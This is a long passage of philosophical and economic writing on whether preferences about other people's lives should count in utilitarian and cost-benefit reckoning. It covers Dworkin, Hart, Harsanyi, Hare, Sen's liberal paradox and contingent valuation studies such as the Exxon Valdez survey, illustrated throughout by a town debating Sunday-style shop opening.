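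Religious and traditional objections are harder to exclude than racial prejudice, because they often come with reasons that other people can share. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws despite their religious origins, because they had come to serve the secular purpose of giving everyone the same day of rest. The seventy objectors could make this argument to their council. The traders could then ask whether the objectors would accept a common day of rest on a Tuesday. If nearly all refused and couldn't say why Tuesday would be less restful, the council would have reason to doubt that they wanted rest.

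## Does counting preferences about other people's lives count someone twice?

If the council counts only what residents want for themselves, it will count the shopping and the noise, but not how the seventy feel about other people's trading. Opening the shops then yields 75 − 35 = +40. Mill's view of Sunday laws gave the same figure, but he needed a principle of liberty to reach it. Dworkin thought utilitarians could reach it from their own premises, because counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals.

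### The medicine and the pool

Dworkin made this argument in The New York Review of Books and included it in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). It has five steps:

1. Utilitarianism appeals to people because it seems to treat everyone as an equal. It weighs preferences only by how many people have them and how strong they are.
2. Some of the preferences people have are external.
3. If officials count these, your chance of getting what you want depends partly on how much other people like or respect you and your way of life.
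4. A policy that wins only because of such preferences doesn't treat the people it harms as equals.
5. Utilitarians should therefore count only personal preferences.

One of Dworkin's examples is about scarce medicine. Suppose a black patient would gain 10 units from the only dose, and a white patient, who is less ill, would gain 6. Ten healthy racists each prefer, by half a unit, that the white patient gets it. If we count only the patients, the black patient should get the dose, by 10 to 6. If we also count the racists, the white patient should get it, by 11 to 10, and the black patient goes untreated because of the racists' views about black people.

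Dworkin thought that friendly preferences distort the sum too. When non-swimmers support the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own. He called this "a form of double counting". Non-swimmers who support the pool because they think the theatre is immoral similarly disadvantage actors and audiences.

If the argument works, it removes a standard objection to utilitarianism, that utilitarians would have to ban gay sex if the majority wanted a ban strongly enough. The majority's preference is external, so it wouldn't count. Mill's conclusion about private conduct would then follow from utilitarianism itself.

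### When nobody can separate the strands

Dworkin admitted that officials often can't tell how much of a preference is personal. He thought counting the white law student's preference for white classmates would be as unfair as directly counting the contempt behind it.

Prejudice can also affect arguments that seem to be about money. In 1946 the University of Texas refused to admit a black applicant, Heman Sweatt, to its law school. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee defending this policy. Its members point out that law firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers, and that former students would stop giving to the school if it admitted black applicants. Everyone wants a richer state and a better law school, and these preferences are personal. But the policy serves these preferences only because other people are prejudiced. Dworkin concludes that where prejudice is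 widespread, no utilitarian argument for putting its victims at a disadvantage can be fair, since nobody could show that the argument would still work without the prejudice.

This is why he turned to rights. A constitution can't separate people's personal preferences from their external ones, but it can protect the liberties that external preferences are most likely to threaten.

Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences has the odd result that selfish support for a bad policy has more weight than principled support for it. A white applicant who wants to exclude black applicants just to improve his own chances has a personal preference, which Dworkin would count. He wouldn't count the preference of someone who supports the same policy out of conviction, because that preference is external.

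The town's 35 units of distress are hard to classify for the same reason. Opening yields +5 if the council treats the distress as personal and counts it, and +40 if it treats the distress like the law student's preference and excludes it. Dworkin's argument supports excluding it.

### Hart on counting once

Hart (1979), in *Between Utility and Rights*, denied that anyone counts twice in the pool case. Real double counting would give a Brahmin's preference twice the weight of an Untouchable's. Here the swimmer and the neighbour who doesn't swim each have one preference, and each preference counts once. Ignoring the neighbour's would be "undercounting", which Hart thought was presumably just as bad.

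Hart also considered the 1967 reform of the law on gay sex in England. He thought it might have succeeded because heterosexual liberals, who wanted the freedom for other people, outweighed the heterosexuals who opposed it. If external preferences corrupt a decision, they corrupted this one. But it is hard to see how counting the liberals' preferences failed to treat people as equals.

Hostile preferences fit the phrase "double counting" even less well, because they don't reinforce anyone's wishes for themselves. Hart suspected that Dworkin really objected to the view of people these preferences express. He didn't accept that objection either. When a minority loses a fair count, the message may be only "You and your supporters are too few", and its members can keep trying to persuade the others. A majority may think a practice is sinful and still regard the people who engage in it as equals,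 and may even be acting out of concern for them.

Hart thought that Dworkin was wrong to base these freedoms on equality. A tyrant who banned every religion would treat all believers alike, but would do more harm than one who banned a single faith. Personal preferences can also threaten important freedoms. Suppose the thirty wanted to hold religious services instead of opening shops, and the noise cost each neighbour 1.1 units instead of 0.5. Counting only personal preferences would then give 75 − 77 = −2, so Dworkin's argument would not protect the worshippers. Hart concluded that some liberties are too valuable to depend on such totals, whichever preferences we count.

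### Sarah and the Nazi

Dworkin replied in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that he had used "double counting" only to summarise his argument, and he didn't insist on the phrase. But he also thought that Hart was treating preferences like votes. If you use your only vote to help someone else and officials throw it away, they have cheated you. But telling a utilitarian official that you want a friend to do well adds to your influence without reducing the weight given to what you want for yourself.

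That is true if officials take the strength of each preference at face value. But some methods for comparing utilities, such as giving everyone the same range, limit each person's total influence. Under those methods, someone who cares a lot about a friend has less influence left for their own interests, so preferences do work like votes. Hart's complaint about undercounting would then be fair.

Dworkin's new argument doesn't depend on counting anything twice. He imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. Utilitarians would reject a constitution that said this openly. But a neutral constitution that counts the preferences of Sarah's admirers would also give her much more than she would otherwise get.

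Counting preferences about other people's lives can count someone twice. If four people each add a quarter of Sarah's welfare to their own utility, the sum of everyone's utilities gives her welfare a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. If four people each subtract a quarter of Jacob's welfare because they hate him, his welfare gets a weight of zero. With eight such people, the weight is −1, and the total goes up when he suffers.

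Dworkin then argues that a utilitarian can't consistently count such preferences. His example is a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are.

1. Utilitarianism is a theory of justice, on which nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have their preferences satisfied.
2. A utilitarian has to think this theory is true, and that any theory contradicting it is false.
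3. The Nazi's theory contradicts it, so officials should oppose what the Nazi wants.
4. If officials count the Nazi's political preference like any other, they have to try to satisfy it as energetically as any other.
5. Officials can't have a duty both to defeat a preference and to satisfy it, so utilitarians must leave political preferences out.

Utilitarians can stay neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a children's game, because their theory of justice favors neither, but that theory conflicts with the Nazi's view. Dworkin extended the argument to moralistic preferences. Utilitarians don't accept that some people's sexual tastes deserve less weight because they are degrading, so they can't count the preferences of people who want to ban acting on those tastes for that reason.

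Dworkin also answered Hart's point about messages. If gay sex really caused violent crime, which he called incredible, a ban could express only that gay people's interests had to yield to everyone's safety. But if the case for a ban depends on the majority's disgust, gay people have to suffer because others find their lives disgusting. The contempt is then part of the justification, not just something people might read into the result.

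### Is there really a contradiction?

Utilitarians can reply that the Nazi's theory is false but his disappointment is still bad, just as a teacher can mark an answer wrong and be sorry that the pupil is upset. Dworkin considered this obvious reply too quick. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) raises a related doubt about the contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won in a utilitarian count, he would get what he wanted, but for a utilitarian reason that undermines his own theory.

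This seems right, because utilitarian officials promise only to give a preference weight, not to satisfy it, and they can do that while rejecting the belief behind it. Dworkin himself accepted that a more modest utilitarianism would involve no contradiction if it only helped people with different political theories choose a constitution.

But his argument still works against some utilitarians. If you became a utilitarian because you thought everyone's life should matter equally, you wouldn't want a procedure that gives Sarah's welfare a weight of 2 and Jacob's a weight of −1, even if it counted every preference once. If you became one because you think suffering is bad, whoever suffers and whatever the cause, you have less reason to ignore the pain of Jacob's enemies. Dworkin and Hart disagree partly because Hart has in mind counting each preference equally, while Dworkin means each person's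 claim to a life of their own.

Mixed motives remained a problem. Some people object to the public display of pornography because they think others shouldn't look at it, while some want to protect the kind of sexual relationships they hope to have themselves. Dworkin thought that ignoring both groups' objections would be unfair to the second group, so he would allow limits on public display as long as the limits did no serious damage to the people affected, even in those people's own eyes. The town could similarly let shops open but keep stalls and signs out of the main square.

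### Does the rule leave out too much?

People who want to help the poor also have external preferences. Michael Winger, a lawyer, pointed this out in a letter to The New York Review of Books in July 1976. He said that arguments for welfare programmes, or for any kind of charity, must depend on such preferences.

Dworkin replied that it isn't wrong to have external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without them. He objected only to using their popularity as an argument. A welfare programme may satisfy more personal preferences than it frustrates, since the poor want the money for themselves. It may also be fair, and its fairness doesn't depend on how many people want it. Dworkin later made the same point about the reformers of 1967, whose argument that the old law was unjust would have been equally good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed.

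This answers Winger's complaint for anyone who believes in fairness independently of utility, but a strict utilitarian can't use the second half of the answer. Suppose a programme takes 60p from each of ninety taxpayers, spends £4 of the £54 on administration, and gives ten poor people £5 each. Suppose also that a pound is worth one unit to everybody, and that each taxpayer would give up 70p to see the poor get this money. All hundred people want the programme. But if we count only personal preferences, it yields 50 − 54 = −4, and a utilitarian has to reject it. In practice a pound usually does more for the poor, so personal preferences alone would often justify the programme. But a rule that counts only those preferences can still reject something everyone wants, and the charge of "double counting" isn't enough to justify that.

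Other losses are less serious than they look. Dworkin mentions foreign aid and conservation for later generations, but utilitarians can support both by counting the foreigners and the later generations themselves, without counting our concern for them. They can't do this for a wilderness that nobody will ever visit, except by counting the animals in it.

In *Glosses on Dworkin*, the lawyer Regan (1978) attacked the use of the rule to identify rights. Dworkin had proposed protecting liberties that external preferences were likely to threaten, and had said that minimum-wage laws were unlikely to reflect such preferences. Regan thought that almost every law in a large and varied democracy reflects them, and that minimum-wage laws pass because people who won't be affected by them think they are just. Dworkin himself had conceded that people vote for legislators who share their ideas of justice,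 and asked, "How else should they decide for whom to vote?" If most laws depend on external preferences, we can't tell which liberties deserve protection just by asking which laws do.

Regan suggested giving some preferences extra weight instead. We would protect speech because it matters so much to people, not because censors have the wrong kind of motive. This is close to Hart's view, and we wouldn't have to investigate why people want what they want. But someone has to choose the weights, and people who value a common day of rest would want extra weight for that too.

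### Goodwill and malice

Harsanyi had a narrower reason for excluding some preferences. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he bases morality on goodwill towards other people, and says that goodwill towards one person can never oblige me to help them hurt another out of malice. He therefore leaves out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He still counts the malicious person as a member of the moral community, but excludes the malicious part of their personality.

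This rule keeps generosity and a concern for justice, so it would count the ninety taxpayers. It would also count most of the objectors, who want to keep a holy day and don't want to hurt the traders. Harsanyi later excluded all external preferences, which would remove the objectors' disapproval from the count. But the argument from goodwill doesn't obviously justify this, because I can have goodwill towards people whose religious hopes for their town are sincere.

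Another gap in the argument is that it explains why I needn't help a sadist hurt someone, but not why I should ignore the sadist's pleasure when nobody gets hurt. Suppose a man enjoys watching films of real accidents that happened long ago. If he watches alone and his hobby doesn't affect how he treats people, letting him watch doesn't help him harm anyone.

Harsanyi also knew that he lacked a general test. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson thought we only have to respect people's legitimate interests, but Harsanyi says that Nelson gave no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Such a criterion would be useful when a poor person resents a rich neighbour, because the poor person may be envious, or may correctly believe that the neighbour's wealth is unjust, or both.

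In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Goodin (1995) argues that we should look more closely at the reasons behind a preference. He starts from the problem that we can't distinguish a starving person's relief at being fed from a sadist's satisfaction by utility figures alone. Many theorists respond by giving people rights against meddlesome preferences, but Sen showed that such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. Goodin thinks this move from utility to rights is premature, and that we should first see if we can launder any "dirty" preferences. He says we hesitate to do this because we usually treat preferences as bare rankings and don't ask what underlies them.

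In the town, two objectors might prefer closed shops to open ones by the same margin. One wants a day when her family and friends are all free, and the other despises the traders. A council that knew this could count the first objector's preference and exclude the second's. But it would have to find out people's motives, and a policy of excluding malice would give malicious objectors a reason to lie, for example by saying they wanted time with their families.

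### Counting bad preferences anyway

Harsanyi names the philosopher J. J. C. Smart as someone who took the opposite view. Smart's half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, a book he wrote with Bernard Williams, describes a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that other beings exist and are in terrible pain, and is delighted. Smart thinks this universe is better than one in which the inhabitant is miserable about the imaginary pain, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody to harm. We find this hard to accept because real sadists hurt people.

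Smart's example separates a sadist's pleasure from its usual effects, and without those effects it isn't clear what is bad about the pleasure. But Smart is talking about happiness, so his example gives us no reason to count a malicious wish that makes nobody feel any better when it comes true.

R. M. Hare counted preferences as well as pleasures. In his essay in the Sen and Williams volume, he argues that moral judgements must apply equally to everyone in the same situation, whichever position we occupy ourselves. He concludes that we should give equal weight to equally strong preferences, after correcting them for ignorance and confusion. He counts ideals too, so a religious objector's hopes for the town would go into the sum, along with the preferences of people who don't share them.

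Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause, we ought to satisfy it. But he thought that no actual Nazi had such a strong desire. He also thought that sadists normally enjoy themselves less than their victims suffer, that we can often cure sadists or offer them other pleasures, and that letting them have their way would have terrible side effects.

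These are good reasons not to worry about a single fanatic, but they are less reassuring about large numbers of people with mild prejudices. A persecuted man might lose 1,000 units while each of 2,000 neighbours gains only one. Bentham faced the same difficulty with the 10,000 people who wanted a man in prison, and hoped that argument would reduce their antipathy.

Hare answered by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, he thought, we should follow fairly simple principles, including principles about rights, and feel bad about breaking them. When we have time and enough information, we can think critically about which principles would serve everyone's interests best if people generally accepted them. Our intuitions suit ordinary cases, so he didn't think fantastic examples about Nazis could refute the theory.

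In an example from Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), Tom has an overwhelming desire to have sex with Ann, who has only a slight preference not to have sex with him just now. Her right to refuse gives her more protection in this case than the strength of their preferences would justify. But Hare thinks a principle giving her this right serves people's interests better overall, when we count those interests equally.

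This seems a reasonable account of why a utilitarian should defend the right, although many people would say that Tom's desire shouldn't have counted against Ann in the first place. The account also makes her right depend on what happens in societies that accept different principles. We can be confident about those effects in the case of rape, but it is much harder to say whether towns do better in the long run if they let majorities protect a holy day.

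Hare and Harsanyi also disagree about envy. Hare uses the envy and hatred that inequality produces as an argument for a more equal society. Harsanyi would not count the envy, so he would have to rely on other arguments, such as the greater value of money to the poor.

### When does concern for others cancel out?

Economists have asked a similar question about altruism, where the charge of double counting is partly right. The answer depends on whether people care about someone's welfare as a whole or about one particular thing that person has. *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (Paul Milgrom, 1993) and *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Theodore Bergstrom, 2006) explain what goes wrong when we add concern for others to a project's benefits and forget the costs.

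Suppose a handrail is worth £80 to Ann but would cost her £100. Ben cares about her overall welfare and values each pound she gains or loses at 50p.

| What we count | Ann's benefit | Ann's cost | Ben's concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's own gains and losses | +80 | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Ben's concern for her benefit as well | +80 | −100 | +40 | +20 |
| Ben's concern for her benefit and her cost | +80 | −100 | +40 − 50 | −30 |

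Buying the handrail would make Ann worse off, so she shouldn't buy it, and Ben doesn't want her to. The total in the second row wrongly favors buying it because it includes Ben's pleasure at her having a handrail but leaves out his regret at what she paid. Including both makes the total 1.5 times the original, so she still shouldn't buy it. If everyone in a town cared equally about everyone else, adding their concern would likewise multiply the sum by a single number. That fits Ng's view that a utilitarian can leave such concern out.

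Unequal concern can change the sum. Suppose a project gains Ann £40 and costs Ben £50. Their own gains and losses come to −£10, but adding Ben's concern for Ann, worth £20, gives +£10. Like Sarah, Ann has extra weight because someone cares about her. But no way of sharing the cost would benefit them both, because Ben would need at least £60 from Ann to end up no worse off, which is more than she gains.

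The ninety taxpayers are different, because together they value an extra pound for the poor at more than a pound. They would all gain from a joint gift, but they would gain even more by handing over the £54 directly, without spending £4 on administration. Their generosity is a reason to give money to the poor, but it doesn't justify choosing a wasteful way to do so.

None of this applies if Ben cares about only one part of Ann's life. Suppose he wants her to have a handrail, values this at £40, and doesn't mind what she pays. If he contributes £30 and she pays the other £70, each of them is £10 better off. His preference makes this deal possible, so leaving it out would be a mistake for anyone looking for deals that benefit both sides.

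Some objectors may say they want the shops shut for the traders' own good. If they cared about the traders' welfare as a whole, they would also have to count the 2.5 units that each trader or shopper loses when the shops stay closed. If they want only that the traders keep the holy day, however much they lose by it, their concern doesn't cancel out. Adding it to the sum can make the total higher with the shops closed, without counting anybody twice.

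## Can individual liberty be kept if every preference counts?

A council that adds up every preference may keep the shops shut even if it thinks that whether to open is each trader's own business, because many mild objections can outweigh a few strong wishes. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that counting everyone's preferences can conflict with liberty even if we never add them up and defer to people only when they all agree.

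### Three conditions

Sen wanted a method that takes everyone's ranking of the options and tells us which options are better for society, without going round in a circle. He imposed three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method has to work whatever rankings people have.
- **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher for society.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each decide one matter of their own. For each of them there is a pair of options such that whichever one they prefer ranks higher for society, whatever anyone else thinks.

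Sen was thinking of choices like whether your walls are pink or white, or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. The third condition is weak, because even a country of millions would meet it if just two people had one such choice each. Sen proved that no method meets all three conditions.

### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather have Prude read it and be uncomfortable.

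| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each of them decides whether to read the book or leave it unread. Then:

1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading is better than nobody reading.
2. Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it, so nobody reading is better than Prude reading.
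3. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

Whichever option we pick, another one ranks above it.

A cycle can arise even when the two people decide between pairs with no option in common. Suppose Ann decides between a and b, and Ben decides between c and d. Ann ranks the options d, a, b, c, and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a. Then a beats b by Ann's choice, b beats c because both prefer it, c beats d by Ben's choice, and d beats a because both prefer it. If Ann and Ben decide between the same two options, a cycle arises whenever they disagree. Adding more people doesn't rule out these cycles, because they might share every preference on which Ann and Ben agree.

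### Would better measurement help?

The proof uses only rankings. Tripling all of Lewd's utilities would change nothing, and neither would a perfect hedonimeter. Utilitarians never run into the cycle, because totals are numbers and can't go round in a circle. But they avoid it by overriding at least one of the two rights. Here is one set of utilities that fits the rankings:

| | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
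|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's utility | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Lewd's utility | 0 | +6 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| Total of personal preferences only | 0 | −2 | +3 |

If every preference counts, Prude has to read the book. Different utility numbers could preserve one of the rights, but never both, because total utility is always higher when Prude reads the book than when Lewd does.

If we count only personal preferences, as Dworkin recommended, Lewd gets the book and nobody makes Prude read it. But Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that both would rather Prude read it. Counting only personal preferences therefore protects their liberty but leads to an outcome they both like less.

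Comparing people's welfare can help us decide whose right should give way. Under a rule in a 1978 paper by the economist Kotaro Suzumura, reprinted in his book *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), people lose the right to insist on an option if the alternative is at least as good for whoever is worst off. Suzumura proved that rights limited in this way are compatible with the Pareto principle. But Lewd's liberty then depends on how much Prude minds. If the utilities in the table are comparable, Lewd loses the right to read the book because reading it would leave Prude at −5, and nobody reads it.

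### Preferences that meddle

Some of Sen's critics thought he had misunderstood liberalism. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that it has no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would defend your freedom to read a book only as long as nobody objected. His objection seems right, since people rarely need a right to protect choices that nobody else minds.

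Julian Blau (1975) looked for the source of the problem in people's preferences instead. A meddler, in Blau's sense, cares more about someone else's choice than about their own, and we can sometimes tell this from rankings alone. Ann ranks d, a, b, c. The choice between a and b is her own business, and the choice between d and c is Ben's. Because a and b both fall between d and c in her ranking, her preference for d over c must be stronger than her preference for a over b. Ben is a meddler too, and so are Prude and Lewd. Only rankings like these produce the cycles, so one person who isn't a meddler is enough to prevent them.

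We could give up the first condition by assuming that there are no meddlers, but meddlers exist, and a constitution can't choose its citizens' preferences. Sen thought that liberty might depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's choices. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the same conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting preferences doesn't easily resolve it there either. Republicans think you are unfree if others have the power to interfere with you at will, even if those people happen to be tolerant.

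### Trading rights away

Prude and Lewd could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. Allan Gibbard (1974) argued that people may use their rights or bargain them away, and that stopping such a deal might be too paternalistic. Allowing such deals weakens the third condition. Prude still has a right not to read but waives it, so we no longer have to rank nobody reading above Prude reading.

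The holy day is a good test of this idea. Take the earlier deal in which the objectors pay each trader £28 to stay shut, which everyone prefers to having the shops open with no payment. Opening is up to the traders, and the objectors decide what to do with their own money. Then:

1. Traders who have the money would still rather open, so "open and paid" is better than "shut and paid".
2. If the shops are going to open anyway, the objectors would rather keep their money, so "open and unpaid" is better than "open and paid".
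3. Everyone prefers "shut and paid" to "open and unpaid".

This is another cycle, and almost any purchase would produce one, since buyers would like to keep their money and sellers their goods. We still consider buying and selling compatible with liberty because people may exchange what is theirs, which is Gibbard's point.

Sen replied that a deal over the book would be hard to enforce. Once Prude has the book, Prude would rather not read it, and Lewd could be sure that Prude had read it only by watching. Gibbard's example of bedroom walls has a similar problem. Mr A would rather have white walls than yellow, but cares even more that Mr B's are white. Mr B would rather have yellow walls, but cares even more that Mr A's are yellow. If each chooses his own colour, A has white walls and B has yellow. Both would be happier the other way round, so they might agree to swap colours. But this is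 a prisoners' dilemma, because each would then gain by secretly repainting his own walls, and if both did, they would be back where they started.

Suzumura finds it hard to accept that people should be assigned bedroom walls in a colour they dislike. That is a good objection to an official imposing the colours on the basis of the two men's rankings, but a much weaker one if the men agreed to the colours themselves. As Chang says, the difficulty of enforcing a deal doesn't show that its outcome would be bad.

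Sen also thought that Lewd might refuse the deal because Lewd believes people should read what they like. Chang replies that Lewd then doesn't prefer, all things considered, that Prude read the book, so the preference isn't unanimous and there is no conflict. This reply works if preferences are what people would choose. If we instead rank options by how happy people would be, Lewd has turned down a deal that would have made both of them happier, and the conflict remains. But it is much less troubling, because Lewd is entitled to turn down happiness on principle.

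Gibbard's formal rule for waiving rights is easier to challenge than the basic idea behind it. Under that rule, people waive a right if using it could provoke responses that leave them no better off than before. The economist Jerry Kelly proposed that they should waive it only if they could end up worse off. Suzumura proved that with this seemingly small change, no method works for all possible preferences.

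### Choosing a shirt

Robert Nozick (1974) argued that rights let people fix some features of the world but do not rank outcomes. In his view, once people have exercised their rights, society can rank whatever options remain, "if there are any choices left to make".

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura defended a similar view in 1992 with an example about shirts. A conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other will wear, so each chooses the shirt that rules out their own worst outcome. For the conformist, that outcome is wearing white while the other wears blue, so the conformist wears blue. For the non-conformist, it is both of them wearing blue, so the non-conformist wears white.

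The conformist would now rather be in white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in the colour of his own shirt. If Sen's condition lets him decide between these two outcomes, the result violates his right, even though he chose the shirt himself and nobody interfered. Giving both men this kind of right over every such pair would be worse, because whatever they wore, one of them would want to change. Their rights would then conflict even without the Pareto principle.

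The three economists therefore describe rights with a "game form", which lists what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions, without mentioning preferences. This is closer than Sen's condition to what we usually mean by a right to choose a shirt. It also removes the cycle, since Prude's right not to read no longer implies that the outcome where nobody reads is better.

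But it doesn't guarantee an outcome that satisfies the Pareto principle. If Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, both have exercised their rights, but both would have preferred Prude to read it instead. The three economists believe this conflict persists under virtually every plausible account of rights. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can return even if we allow people to describe the same events differently.

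### When agreement loses its authority

Sen's own solution limits the Pareto principle. In 1976 he distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count. Prude may hate the idea of Lewd reading the book and still think that feeling shouldn't affect who gets it.

In Suzumura's analysis of the case, the ranking that respects both rights puts Lewd reading first, nobody reading second and Prude reading third. Suppose Prude is a liberal, meaning someone who wants their preferences to count only where they fit a ranking that respects everyone's rights. Prude then withdraws the preference for reading the book over letting Lewd read it. That preference is no longer unanimous, so Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal, because one person is enough to prevent unanimity. But in Ann and Ben's case, the choice can be a, c or a tie between them, depending on who is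 liberal and which of several possible rankings they adopt.

This solution is attractive when someone wants to withdraw a preference. Sen also suggested that an outsider might decide not to count parts of people's preferences, which is harder to justify. He complained that in Gibbard's system "the axe" always falls on rights and never on the Pareto principle. But if Prude and Lewd both want to trade, an outsider who stops them isn't protecting a freedom that either of them wants to use. The outsider would need another reason, such as a belief that society shouldn't help people act on spite.

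### Filters and unanimity

Sen's theorem shows that if society must always follow unanimous preferences, it can't always let even two people make one decision each, at least if a right to decide means that a person's preference determines how society ranks two outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that we should filter out external preferences (preferences about other people's lives), because a filter that always protects those decisions must sometimes override what everyone wants.

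The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this as a reason to count every preference, including objectionable ones. They argue that any measure of social welfare that depends on something besides people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

Chang replies that principles of fairness are for settling conflicts, and that there is no conflict when everyone agrees. He would count external preferences when everybody prefers one option to another, and might ignore them otherwise. Applying this rule to one pair of options at a time would bring back Prude and Lewd's cycle, so he also lets people waive their rights, as Gibbard did.

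Kaplow and Shavell object that tiny changes could then make a large difference. Suppose everyone prefers a new law to the old one, but one person gains only a penny from it. If that person lost a penny instead, we would have to ignore everybody's external preferences. Chang answers that the law may be unfair to that person if they lose a penny, but is unfair to nobody if they gain one. That difference is real, but a change of two pence seems a very small basis for deciding whether thousands of other people's preferences count.

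In the town, unless someone offers the traders a deal they would accept, the two sides share no preference to which the Pareto principle would apply. Sen's theorem therefore gives the council no reason to count the objectors' disapproval or to ignore it.

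## How do public cost-benefit rules treat moral preferences?

Sen's theorem leaves open whether disapproval counts, but an official writing a regulation has to decide. Since 1981, the White House has required US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, in money where possible. When a regulation protects dolphins or prisoners, the agency has to put a dollar value on any concern other people have for them, mention that concern without pricing it, or leave it out.

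The standard price is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get or prevent something. Where possible, economists infer it from what people do, for example from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They add up the amounts for everyone affected, and a policy passes if the gains exceed the losses. The winners don't have to compensate the losers, as they would in the deals Hanson had in mind.

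### Rich and poor residents

At the earlier rate of £10 a unit, the town's thirty would pay £750 in all to have the shops open and the seventy would pay £1,400 to keep them shut, so the shops stay closed. If the thirty were richer, and a pound were worth half as much to them, they would pay £50 each for the same 2.5 units, or £1,500 in all. The shops would then open, even though nobody's feelings about the holy day had changed.

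The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein discuss this objection in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017). They point out that poor people spend less on safety because they need the money for other things, such as their children's school supplies. A regulation that made them buy more safety than they would choose could leave them worse off. This is a good reply when the people who benefit also pay, but it doesn't apply to the seventy, who would lose their holy day to richer neighbours and get nothing in return. US agencies avoid the problem for deaths by using one figure for everybody, which was about $9 million per life when Posner and Sunstein wrote.

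Another remedy is to give more weight to a poor person's money. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* recommends such weights as a way to overcome bias against people on low incomes. Under one common formula, we divide the median income by the person's income and raise the result to the power 1.4. A dollar to someone on half the median income then counts as 2^1.4, or about 2.6 dollars. The choice of 1.4 brings back the comparison between people that Robbins thought unscientific, but leaving the dollars unweighted amounts to choosing a power of zero. (Britain's wellbeing-adjusted life years count a point of satisfaction equally for rich and poor.)

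### Paying for what one will never use

What people spend to travel to a lake to fish reveals something about its value to them, but this spending doesn't capture the lake's value to someone who never plans to visit and is glad it exists. Economists now call this existence value, and the economist John Krutilla drew attention to it in the 1960s. It is one of several non-use values, along with the wish to leave something for later generations. The distress that Landsburg's Granola McMustardseed feels about drilling in a distant wilderness also reflects a non-use value.

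Economists can infer little about non-use values from what people buy, so they ask about them in surveys, a method known as contingent valuation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, these surveys typically ask how much people would pay, in higher prices or taxes, for a particular action. The answers can matter in court. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down an Interior Department rule for assessing environmental damage because the rule left out most non-use values.

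In March of that year, the tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Most Americans would never see the polluted coast. The state of Alaska hired the economist Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate, in dollars, how much the damage mattered to those Americans.

In 1991 Carson's team interviewed 1,043 people in their homes across the country. Interviewers used maps and photographs to describe the spill, then explained a plan to prevent a second spill like it over the next ten years by having ships escort tankers through the area. They asked each person to vote for or against the plan if it would cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, with the amount chosen at random. They then asked people who had voted yes about a higher amount, and people who had voted no about a lower one. About two thirds voted yes at $10, and about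 a third at $120.

The team estimated that the median household would pay about $31, which gave a total of $2.8 billion across roughly 91 million households. The median was a cautious choice because a few people would pay far more than most. It shows what tax a majority would accept, but adding up everyone's willingness to pay requires the mean. When the team reanalysed the data in 2003, a conservative estimate of the mean gave a total of nearly $5 billion.

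### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In one of the studies Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred therefore raised the payment by only a tenth. Each bird was worth 4 cents to a household in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. We might expect people to pay less per bird as the number rises, but it is hard to believe that the first 20,000 birds are worth $78 and the next 180,000 only $10 more.

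In *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had suggested that people who give answers like these are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling that comes from contributing to a worthy cause. That feeling depends much more on the cause than on how much the money achieves. In a telephone survey, they asked one group how much they would pay for a broad range of environmental services, and another how much they would pay for only a small part of it, equipment and trained staff for rescues after disasters. The median answers were $50 for the broad range and $25 for the small part. They also asked some people how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and found that these ratings predicted how much other people would pay for the same causes.

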